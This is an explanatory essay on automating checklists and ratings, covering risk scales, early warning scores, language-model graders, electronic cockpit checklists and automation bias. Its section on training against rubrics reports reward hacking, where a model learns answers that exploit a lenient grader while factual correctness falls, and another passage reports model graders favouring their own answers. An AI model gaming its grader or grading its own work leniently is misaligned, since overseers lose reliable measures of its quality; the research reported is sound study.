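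The computer could plausibly do worse for several reasons. It had no data on offences outside New South Wales or sentences that the state's prison service had not supervised, such as some suspended ones. It could not detect a sexual motive in an offence like murder. Some codes in the database covered several types of offence, so Bell and Howard had to assign each code to its most common type. Agreement with the psychologists was almost perfect for age (0.99) and weakest for the number of earlier sexual offences (0.67), which is among the strongest predictors.

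The intraclass correlation between the two methods was 0.90 for the six-item total. This statistic does not measure how often two scores are identical, so it does not support Bell and Howard's reading that both methods gave 90% of the men the same score. It also does not show which scorer is wrong. Agreement was similar in Minnesota, where the computer's scores were the better predictors.

Earlier attempts to automate such scales had mixed results too. Bell and Howard describe a Canadian study from 2001 in which a four-item scale predicted sexual reoffending when people scored it but not when a computer scored it from police records. In New Zealand, researchers automated seven of the ten items of the original Static-99, and their version predicted about as well as hand scoring.

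### Errors that are not random

A children's hospital in Colorado found frequent errors in hand scoring but little sign that they made the forecasts worse. Lockwood, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPEWS*, studied the hospital's early warning score for four and a half months in 2018. Nurses calculated the score by hand as usual, while the electronic record calculated it in the background, where staff could not see it. Lockwood and colleagues then checked 23,514 pairs of scores to see whether the points for breathing were at least as high as the child's breathing rate required. The computer's points passed this check 99.97% of the time and the nurses' points 86%. (The computer's seven failures turned out to be a mistake in the check itself, which used children's ages in months where the computer used days.)

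The check could not detect points that were too high, and it covered only one part of the score, so the nurses' true error rate was probably above 14%. Their totals averaged 0.34, compared with 0.65 for the automatic version. Part of that gap arose because the hospital had updated some of the normal ranges for the automatic version.

Yet the computer's scores were hardly better at predicting emergencies. Their AUC was 0.01 higher for calls to the rapid response team and 0.02 higher for unplanned transfers to intensive care, and neither difference was statistically significant. Fewer than 1% of scores preceded such an event, so the study may have missed a modest advantage. Staff could also see the nurses' scores, and a high score may have prompted some of the calls it was supposed to predict.

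Another possibility is that the nurses' errors contained information about the outcome. Lockwood and colleagues suspect that a nurse who is not worried about a child may enter a 0 or a 1 without going through the scoring card, while a worried nurse scores more carefully, or even deliberately too high. If nurses tend to worry about the right children, their errors are related to the outcome. The attenuation formula assumes they are not, so it would exaggerate the harm the errors do.

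Although this could be an argument for keeping the nurse's arithmetic, mistakes included, Lockwood and colleagues would rather calculate the score automatically and record the nurse's worry separately. They argue that the score is meant to draw attention to a child before anyone is worried, so a score that rises only after the nurse becomes concerned comes too late. Their approach seems better, because a doctor who reads a total of 3 on a chart cannot tell how much of it comes from breathing rate and how much from the nurse's unease.

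### Readings that are wrong from the start

Software that looks up points and adds them still depends on the readings, and breathing rate is a particular weakness. In many high-income countries, it is the only vital sign that staff still measure by watching the patient (Fogarty, Card and colleagues, 2023, *Error in respiratory rate measurement by direct observation*).

Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*, collected 1,121 breathing rates that nurses in Nottingham had recorded for 31 patients. Of these, 22.7% were exactly 20 breaths a minute and only 3.4% were 21. Human physiology doesn't explain such a drop. NEWS2 gives no points for a rate of 20 and 2 points for a rate of 21, so some patients recorded at 20 may well have been due a higher score.

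Gonem and colleagues suggest that some nurses estimated the breathing rate without counting, and that others counted for 15 seconds and multiplied by four, which can only give multiples of four. The patient in the NEWS2 example at the start breathes 22 times a minute, or five and a half times in 15 seconds. A nurse who counts six breaths will record 24, and the patient still gets 2 points. A nurse who counts five will record 20, and the total drops from 7 to 5, which is too low to call the emergency team, even if a tablet adds up the score.

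Counting breaths for longer makthe early warning score more accurate. The review *Respiratory Rate Measurement Using Mobile Applications in Healthcare Settings* includes a small Ugandan study from 2019 in which two nurses took the measurements. With a full minute's count as the reference, 15-second counts led to the right score in 51% of cases and 30-second counts in 75.5%.

Recorded temperatures can also be doubtful, even though a thermometer gives the number. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* found an excess of readings of exactly 36.0 °C at a large group of British teaching hospitals, equal to about 11% of all temperatures. Staff may have been rounding, or entering a normal-looking figure without taking the temperature. Rounding to the nearest ten affected only about 2% of pulse and blood pressure readings.

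Software can also turn a missing reading into a high score. In the hospital system used in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, any vital sign with a value of zero scored 3 points. That is right for a patient in shock whose blood pressure is too low to measure, but wrong if the equipment has failed. The researchers had to check the patients' records to tell these cases apart.

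Sensors that could replace the nurse's count have problems too. The Nottingham patients wore a patch that measured their breathing continuously. Its readings averaged 2.5 breaths a minute higher than the nurses', and individual pairs of readings often differed by much more. When the nurses' readings showed a clear change, the patch showed a change in the same direction only 56% of the time, little better than chance. The nurses may have been guessing, or the patients' movements may have disrupted the patch's readings, but it would take a third measurement to tell.

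Studies have produced conflicting results on whether automatic or nurse-recorded breathing rates predict outcomes better. Gonem and colleagues cite a study of newly admitted patients in which automatic rates predicted death in hospital and nurses' rates did not. They also cite a 2018 study in which nurses' rates were better at predicting admission to intensive care. The researchers in the 2018 study thought nurses might have adjusted the rates they recorded to reflect how ill the patient looked. Nurses can see how deep and laboured the breathing is, and NEWS2 has no item for either.

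## Can a machine rate items that call for judgement?

A machine can add up seven ratings or look up the points for a pulse of 112, but no table can tell it how to rate "the argument is well supported". For a long time, software could only approximate such a rating by counting features that tend to go with good writing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take an essay and the rubric's descriptions and return a rating. How well their ratings match those of trained people depends heavily on the judgement the item requires.

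### How a language model grades

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, uses a typical procedure. Physicians wrote yes-or-no items for each of its 5,000 conversations and gave every item points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a fault. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 of the conversations for Japan and reprints the grader's instructions. For each item, a program sends the grading model the conversation, the chatbot's answer and that item alone. The instructions require an answer to meet every part of the item, but not to include every example listed after "such as". The model returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. Ordinary code then adds up the points for the items the answer met and divides by the total of the positive points.

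Suppose a rubric has three desirable items worth 10, 5 and 5 points and one fault worth −8. An answer that meets the first two items and has the fault scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 20 = 0.35. If an item has several levels, as in an essay rubric, the request also includes a description of each level (an anchor description), and the model picks a level.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for a much longer grading job. AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and some independence) tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The rubrics split this work into 8,316 yes-or-no items, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. For each item, the grading model received the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files from the agent's work, and code combined the verdicts as weighted averages. Grading one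 attempt can take an expert tens of hours, while the model costs about $66 per attempt.

The model's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.83 against those of human experts. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of the items actually met that the grader finds. Researchers often calculate the same figure for "not met" and average the two (macro-F1). A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49 here.

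Only the last step of this procedure is mechanical combination. Hisada and colleagues had one model rate the same 997 items three times, and any two runs gave the same verdict on 92–94% of them. So a model can be inconsistent, as Goldberg's psychologists were, but at less than a cent per rating, running it several times and taking the majority verdict is cheap.

### How closely models and people agree

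Four recent studies compared how often a model and a person agreed to how often two people did. The items in *MKA* (2026) had objective answers, such as whether a calculated value was within a set tolerance. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), the graders checked answers to questions about long chat histories. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals which of two pieces of work was better, without a list of items. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared scores for whole answers to business cases.

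| Study | What counts as agreement | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Same verdict on an objective item | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | Same verdict on an answer | 92.7% | 92.9% and 90.6% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same preference (half credit if only one grader called a tie) | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten percentage points | 46.7% | 40% |

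The measures differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Still, the models agreed least with people on the tasks where people had trouble agreeing with each other.

On HealthBench, OpenAI's grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' ratings. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check and got 0.707. Physicians agree with one another only slightly more. In a subset that Hisada and colleagues examined, physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728, and model graders' agreement with physicians was 0.667 to 0.674.

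On the Japanese version, the models seem to do better than the physicians. Two physicians rating the same answers agreed at 0.756, while five current models, in nine different set-ups, reached 0.795 to 0.851. But the researchers compared the models with final labels, for which they had reviewed and settled the physicians' disagreements. Such labels contain fewer random errors than one physician's ratings. Suppose two physicians are each right on 86% of items and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

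0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

of the time. A model exactly as good as they are would agree with either physician 76% of the time and with the correct labels 86% of the time. Against the final labels, the physicians' own ratings scored 0.858 and 0.898, although those ratings had helped to determine the labels. The best model was therefore about as good as one physician.

The same effect may help explain a result in *SteuerLLM* (2026). Three people with a background in tax law agreed on the grade for only 3 of 20 statements, yet a model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average human score.

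People and models agree less when a checklist item allows partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), their agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 when items were scored only as met or not met, at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. Adding a middle level lowered agreement between people and models by about 20 points.

Medical examinations mix items that call for judgement with more factual ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 92 students in Beijing interviewed a simulated patient, and a teacher and a model scored each interview. The intraclass correlation between teacher and model was 0.54 for about 40 items on the medical history and 0.29 for ten criteria on communication. Only one teacher scored each student, so the study could not measure agreement between teachers directly,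 but differences in teachers' strictness accounted for 23% of the unexplained variation in the history scores and 52% in the communication scores. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, clinicians agreed with a model examiner slightly more than with one another (kappas of 0.39 and 0.33), but both figures are low.

Models have done worse with RoB 2, a tool for judging the risk that flaws in a medical trial have distorted its result. Reviewers rate five areas, such as randomisation and missing data, as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and then give an overall rating. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had a three-person panel and OpenAI's o3 rate 50 trials from published reviews. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.56 among the panel members, 0.36 between the panel and the published reviewers, and 0.23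 between the panel and the model.

In the separate areas, the model's median agreement with the panel was 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the published reviewers. The rule for combining the areas may explain why the model lost this lead in the overall rating. An overall RoB 2 rating is normally at least as bad as the worst area, so one harsh rating can change it. A rater who is too harsh at random 10% of the time will be too harsh in at least one of the five areas in 41% of trials (1 − 0.9⁵). The model rated 34% of the trials as high risk, the panel 22% and the published reviewers 12%. The researchers used o3 in spring 2025, and newer models may do better.

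### Sleep stages and essays

Sleep laboratories compared human and automatic scoring long before language models existed. Scorers follow a shared manual to divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone into 30-second stretches and label each one as waking, REM sleep or one of three other stages, N1 to N3. Programs like the one in *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights* choose a stage using features calculated from these signals, such as the strength of brain waves at different frequencies.

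An early study listed in *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* found 80% agreement between a program and an expert and 77% between two experts. In *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, a program's kappa was 0.59 with one scorer and 0.58 with another, and the kappa between the two scorers was 0.54. These kappas are low partly because the researchers chose 21 of the 31 recordings for poor agreement between the program and the first scorer.

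How well a program compares with human scorers also depends on which scorers it is compared with. *Polysomnography in Transition* describes a meta-analysis in which agreement between human scorers (kappa) was 0.76 overall but only 0.24 for N1, the lightest sleep stage. The three scorers in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reached 0.93 overall and 0.87 for N1. A program with an overall kappa of 0.76 would match the scorers in the meta-analysis but fall well short of these three.

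Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s, when the American researcher Ellis Page had a computer score school essays using features it could count, such as length. By 2023, GPT-4 could rate pupils' short answers about a text on a three-level scale at least as well as expert raters, according to *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023).

General-purpose models still have difficulty rating whole essays. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three of the cheaper current models on essays by people learning English. A human rater's level matched the rounded average of the other raters' levels 51.4% of the time. The models matched the human label only 14% to 30% of the time and mostly rated the essays too low, perhaps because the raters shared expectations of learners that the written rubric left out. But Perplexity's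 Decider, a model built to choose among fixed answers without generating text, matched the human label 51.0% of the time in its better set-up.

On this evidence, machines now do about as well as trained people at labelling sleep stages and at checking whether an answer contains something the rubric spells out. Having that detail in the rubric seems to matter more than using a powerful model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small models gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive models did, provided the rubric included the official answer. Without a rubric, scores rose and the models disagreed more. A general-purpose model is not yet a reliable substitute for a trained rater when judging communication skills, partial credit or the overall quality of a long piece of work.

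### Why agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy

In Minnesota, researchers could check both the caseworkers' and the computer's scores against who later reoffended. Nothing that happens later shows whether an essay's argument was well supported, so researchers usually compare a machine's ratings with other people's. If those people share a mistake, such as giving too much credit for a confident tone, a machine that makes the same mistake will look more accurate than one that doesn't. (Agreement among several models proves even less, because they often make the same errors.)

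When two experts each corrected the sleep stages assigned by the program Somnolyzer, their results were almost identical, with a kappa of 0.99, compared with 0.68 when two experts scored by themselves. The higher kappa could mean that both experts found the right stages or that both left most of the program's errors in place.

A machine can also reach the right rating for the wrong reason. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, looked at medical answers that both clinicians and models had called incomplete. The clinicians and models fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of these cases. For one answer, a clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

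Length is another possible reason. Longer essays usually contain more evidence, so a program that counts words can agree with teachers without detecting any evidence. In a study by Rao and Callison-Burch, a rule matched the human labels for one set of answers to internet forum questions 68.1% of the time, using only whether ChatGPT or a forum user had written each answer. None of the models they tested did significantly better, although those models had the full text.

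### Known faults of model graders

Models tend to rate their own work too generously. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this with items that a simple program can check exactly, such as an instruction to use no commas. Some models were more than 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed item as passed when the answer was their own. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

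Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), the bias was slightly stronger when the models did not know the author. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* reports no favouritism towards a model's own family when the rubric contains the official answer, so precise items may help. But they don't guarantee impartial scoring, since the items in the no-commas test were also precise.

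The wording of an item can change the verdict, or fail to change it when it should. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench items and left the answers alone, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% of verdicts did in the test with the open model Gemma, and 32.2% in the test with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed items, and some may have been faulty. Negatives are a particular problem. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified what had happened in a customer-service conversation but then applied a negated rule the wrong way round.

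Sometimes the item itself is wrong. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that gave 7 points for suggesting that a patient skip or split doses of an antidepressant and deducted 10 for recommending this without first consulting the psychiatrist.

Leniency is common, but it depends on the task. Four of the five models in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) gave scores 2.0 to 6.6 points above those of human experts, and the fifth was 1.1 points below. In *OSReward* (2026), where models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, two-thirds of their errors were accepting an unfinished task. Yet all nine set-ups on the Japanese version of HealthBench were stricter than the final labels. If a model is always too generous by about the same amount, its users can measure the excess on a sample that people have rated and subtract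 it. This correction does not work for errors that depend on an item's wording or on who wrote the answer.

### Training an agent against a rubric

These faults matter more when developers use the scores for training. The model answers a question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the model tends to produce whatever raises its score, whether or not the rubric's writers wanted it.

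Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, nine for including particular points and one for staying on topic. A short answer that includes five of the points and stays on topic gets 6 out of 10. A rambling answer that includes eight of the points but strays off topic gets 8 out of 10, even if a reader would find it worse.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model on 12,519 medical and health questions, each with its own rubric. In one version, the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which makes many mistakes. Early in training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the items for which the trained model had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. Typically, the weak grader had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part item, inferred a statement that the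 answer never made, or given credit for a related topic.

With a better grader, the share of rejected items stayed between 15% and 21%, but the answers still got worse. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

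Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were part of the cause, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) likewise found that medical rubrics can miss important false statements that their writers had not anticipated. The main weakness of the training experiment is that models, not people, judged the answers both with and without the rubric.

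To detect the problem during training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from a different family to grade the same answers and checks whether the gap between the two scores grows. A growing gap can show that the training grader gives credit too easily, but not that the rubric lacks an important item, because both graders use the same rubric.

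## Do people look less carefully when the machine fills in the checklist?

Airline pilots mostly use a checklist to confirm things they have already done from memory, such as setting the flaps before take-off. Even without a computer, they do not always look properly. Observers on 60 flights counted 194 deviations from correct checklist use, about three per flight, according to figures published by the Flight Safety Foundation. On one flight, the first officer forgot a step in setting the cabin pressurisation, and the pilots missed the mistake on two later checklists, although both covered the settings on that panel.

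An electronic checklist connected to the aircraft could detect when a switch is in the wrong position. But pilots who know the computer checks the switch have less reason to check it themselves, and they may also look less at things the computer can't check.

### Twelve crews and a bird strike

Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani tested electronic checklists in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1990. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-four pilots from a large American airline flew in 12 two-person crews, with four crews randomly assigned to each of three types of checklist.

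One type was an ordinary paper checklist. The second appeared on a touchscreen, and a pilot had to touch every item. The computer then checked the setting and either moved on to the next item or turned the item amber. The third type was automatic. As soon as a pilot opened it, the computer checked everything it could sense, about 70% of the items, and showed the completed ones in green, so the pilots dealt only with the rest.

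After a day of training, the crews flew several short trips. As they prepared to leave San Francisco on the last one, they heard there were birds near the end of the runway. Just after take-off, a fire warning came on for nine seconds, and another aircraft reported hitting birds. Both engines lost performance, but the right one was much worse and produced very little thrust. The crews had to work out what had happened and return to the airport, and all of them landed safely.

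In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) analysed the crews' decisions and counted shutting down an engine as an error. Segal describes the error more specifically as shutting down the left engine when the problem was with the right. An experienced pilot also sat in the cockpit and rated the crews from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Checklist | Crews that shut down an engine | Rating for communication and decisions | Rating for checklists, procedures and aircraft handling |
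|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 4 | 3.88 | 3.7 |
| Touch each item | 2 of 4 | 3.83 | 3.6 |
| Automatic | 3 of 4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Later reviews cite the result as 75% against 25%, which is three crews out of four against one out of four. One of the three restarted the engine immediately. Suppose the checklist made no difference and the same four of these eight crews would have shut down an engine anyway. There are 70 ways to divide eight crews into two groups of four, and 17 of them put at least three of those four crews in the automatic group. Chance alone would therefore produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 24% of the time. Combining the two electronic checklists gives five crews out of eight against one out of four, but this is no stronger as evidence, because chance would produce a difference at least that large 27% of the time.

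The observer's ratings point the other way, but they are weak evidence too. They come from one person, who could see which checklist each crew was using. In the emergency itself, the automatic crews did not score significantly higher than the paper crews. Two former captains also rated the crews from video, but they gave nearly everyone a 3. A crew can also communicate well and still shut down the wrong engine.

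In Mosier and colleagues' study, the more automatic the checklist, the fewer pieces of information the crews discussed, and the crews that left both engines running discussed more. Segal later found that the three groups talked roughly equally often, so any difference must have been in what they talked about. Mosier and colleagues concluded that pilots may rely on the checklist's display of the aircraft's state and stop consulting the aircraft's own instruments, which would plausibly explain the errors. The researchers had the same worry about crews who carried out emergency steps from memory, so the problem may arise even without a computer.

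*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) mentions only a "potential down-side" to full automation, which is about as much as an experiment with twelve crews can support. The experiment shows one way an automatic checklist might mislead a crew, but not how often that happens.

### Missing what the machine misses

Better evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking the available evidence. People can then make errors of omission, missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, following the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

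In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that told them when an event needed a response. Occasionally, the computer failed to announce an event. Students with the computer missed 41% of these events, compared with about 3% for students with only the gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

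An aid like this can still be worth having, because the 41% applies only to events the computer failed to announce. If the computer failed to announce a share *f* of all events, and its users caught every event it did announce, they would miss 0.41 × *f* of all events, which is less than 3% when *f* is below about 7%. This assumes that people miss 41% of unannounced events however reliable the computer is, but they may well check even less when it is almost always right.

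Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. The other instruments showed a normal engine, yet every pilot who got the message shut it down. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. The study had no comparison group, but the false memories suggest that the message changed how the pilots saw the rest of the evidence.

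In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied a computer program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of films with the program's marks, and 19 others examined the same films without them. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the program had got wrong. The readers with the program found fewer cancers overall, and the gap was widest for the cancers it had failed to mark properly. Such failures are much rarer in ordinary screening, so the study does not show that the program does harm there. The two groups may also have differed in skill.

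A later analysis, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), suggests that the program's effect depends on the reader. With the program, the 44 weaker readers found slightly more of the easier cancers (up 1.6 percentage points), but the six best readers found fewer of the difficult ones (down 14.5 points). Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but it makes sense that relying on the program would do more harm to readers who are better than it.

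### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that not checking explained fewer than half of the errors people made through automation bias. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and diagnose faults such as a leaking valve. Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had a program that diagnosed each fault, and they could open the system's readings to check the diagnosis. For some, the program also listed the actions to take, or carried them out once the student had confirmed the diagnosis.

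The program made the students faster and reduced their workload. But after a long run of correct diagnoses, it gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Thirteen of the 14 students without the program diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on these readings than they had when the program was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. The students who caught the error may have slowed down because they had already noticed it. Either way, a log showing that someone opened the right data is not proof that they took it in.

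People may also notice the contradiction and decide to trust the machine anyway. Manzey and colleagues think this is unlikely for the 11 students, because the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis and the students were thoroughly trained. But they list it as one possible cause of such errors, along with incomplete checking and inattentive looking. The cause matters because making the evidence easier to reach would help the seven students who skipped it, but probably not the other 11.

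The students checked somewhat less thoroughly when checking took more effort. When two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, they looked at 98% of what they needed. For the hardest faults, where they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened, they completed 91% of the steps. The students whose program carried out the repairs skipped the most steps on these faults, mainly the adjustments.

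In earlier experiments with the same simulation, people also checked the program more thoroughly if they had seen it make a mistake during training. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a failure affected people more than a run of correct results did. Other researchers have found that people make fewer of these errors when they feel accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

It is less clear whether a machine should only give information or also recommend an action. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Compared with having no aid, both improved decisions when they were right and worsened them when they were wrong. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action. In the life-support experiment, however,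 the number of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions of the program, though with only 14 students per version, a real difference could have gone undetected.

General training in AI does not seem to be enough to make people check its advice carefully. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All of them got advice from a language model on six written cases, but half got advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got correct advice. Because no group worked without AI, some of the difference may come from having less useful help.

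### Errors that an electronic checklist prevents

The realistic alternative to an automatic checklist is a person who sometimes misses items. Pilots using paper checklists skip lines and lose their place, and *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) identifies 15 such errors. Boorman worked for Boeing, whose 777 airliner has had an electronic checklist since the 1990s. Like NASA's automatic version, it turns an item green when the aircraft senses the correct setting. A box marks the next incomplete item, so a pilot who is interrupted can see where to continue. If a system fails, the computer queues the right emergency checklist and adds any steps that must wait to the approach or landing checklist.

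Two accidents show what these features could prevent. In 1996, the captain of a DC-9 approaching Houston skipped the line for setting the hydraulic pumps to high. The flaps and landing gear did not extend normally, and the aircraft landed with its wheels up. On the 777, the box would have stopped at the missing item. In Detroit in 1987, a distracted crew skipped the checklist that included the flaps and went on to the next. A warning that should have sounded also failed. The aircraft crashed on take-off and 156 people died. The 777 always displays the next checklist in the sequence, so this crew would have seen the one they had missed, with the flaps item still incomplete.

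To estimate the overall benefit, Boorman and a colleague examined 81 accidents since 1978. For each one, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error and the probability that, if they had, the electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two to get the expected number of accidents prevented, so estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 would count as 0.3 of an accident. The total was 15.2 accidents. A simpler electronic checklist, which keeps the pilot's place but does not sense switches or choose the emergency checklist, would have prevented an estimated 8.3. Nearly half of the estimated benefit therefore came from connecting the checklist to the aircraft.

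Boorman acknowledges that the two Boeing employees who made these estimates were not unbiased. Their method also counts the accidents an electronic checklist might have prevented but not any it might have caused. If pilots looked less carefully because the items were already green, the estimate would not include the resulting accidents. Myers (2016) reports in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* that an unpublished Boeing simulator study found 46% fewer errors with the electronic checklist than with paper. That is better evidence in principle, because the result should reflect new errors as well as prevented ones, but outsiders cannot examine how Boeing counted them.

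These results do not necessarily conflict with the NASA experiment. The Houston and Detroit crews left out a known step, which a sensor can detect reliably, whereas the NASA crews had to decide what was wrong with their engines. A sensor can confirm that a crew has shut down the left engine, but not that this was the correct engine to shut down. An electronic checklist should therefore help most with routine settings and least when the crew first has to work out what is happening.

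A more recent design also carries out some of the steps. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) tested it at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. When a pilot presses a button, the computer moves the switches whose positions it can sense. The pilots still handle the engine controls and any irreversible step, so the computer would not have shut down an engine in the NASA emergency.

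Linskens and colleagues analysed results from 12 airline pilots, six using the new design and six using a copy of the Boeing 787's checklist. All 12 dealt with an electrical and a hydraulic failure. The median time spent on the checklists was lower with the new design, at 501 seconds against 729 for the electrical failure (31% less) and 187 against 322 for the hydraulic one (42% less). With only six pilots in each group, these differences are significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes beforehand that automation could not make the pilots slower.

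The pilots' ratings of their workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly with and without automation. But the median awareness score was lower with automation in both emergencies (15 versus 18.5, and 16.5 versus 21), and the trial was so small that it could easily have missed a real loss of awareness. All the pilots who used the new design wanted more feedback on what the computer had done.

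With the automation, pilots also chose an airport in about half the time, but it is not clear that they used the saved time to think more carefully. After the electrical failure, the nearest airport offered only a type of satellite-guided approach that some airlines do not allow with that fault. None of the 12 pilots, with or without automation, considered whether they could still use it. The trial did not look at automation bias or skill loss, and the pilots did not have to fly the aircraft at the same time.

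### What happens to the skill

Myers notes that American rules require airliners with electronic checklists to carry the paper version as well, in case the display fails. This backup works only if the pilots can still use it properly. The life-support experiment tested a similar change by taking the program away for the last session. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves, with the program only diagnosing the fault or listing the steps, controlled the system better than they had in the first session. Those whose program had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than at the start. Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer, perhaps because they had kept checking the program's diagnoses. These results come from beginners after only a few sessions, and the students who did worse may have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one.

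*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced a program for marking possible growths on the screen. The doctors seemed to lose skill within months. In the three months before the program arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of examinations done without the program. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

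The program may not have caused the decline. Critics such as Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Skill loss is also a less convincing explanation because, even with the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than before they had the program. Something else probably changed at the centres, such as the workload or the mix of patients. If the program did contribute, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

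A randomised experiment from 2026 avoids these problems, but it concerns learning a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete a task with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%, and the assistant had not made them significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

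## Does a checklist work because of the list or because someone asks?

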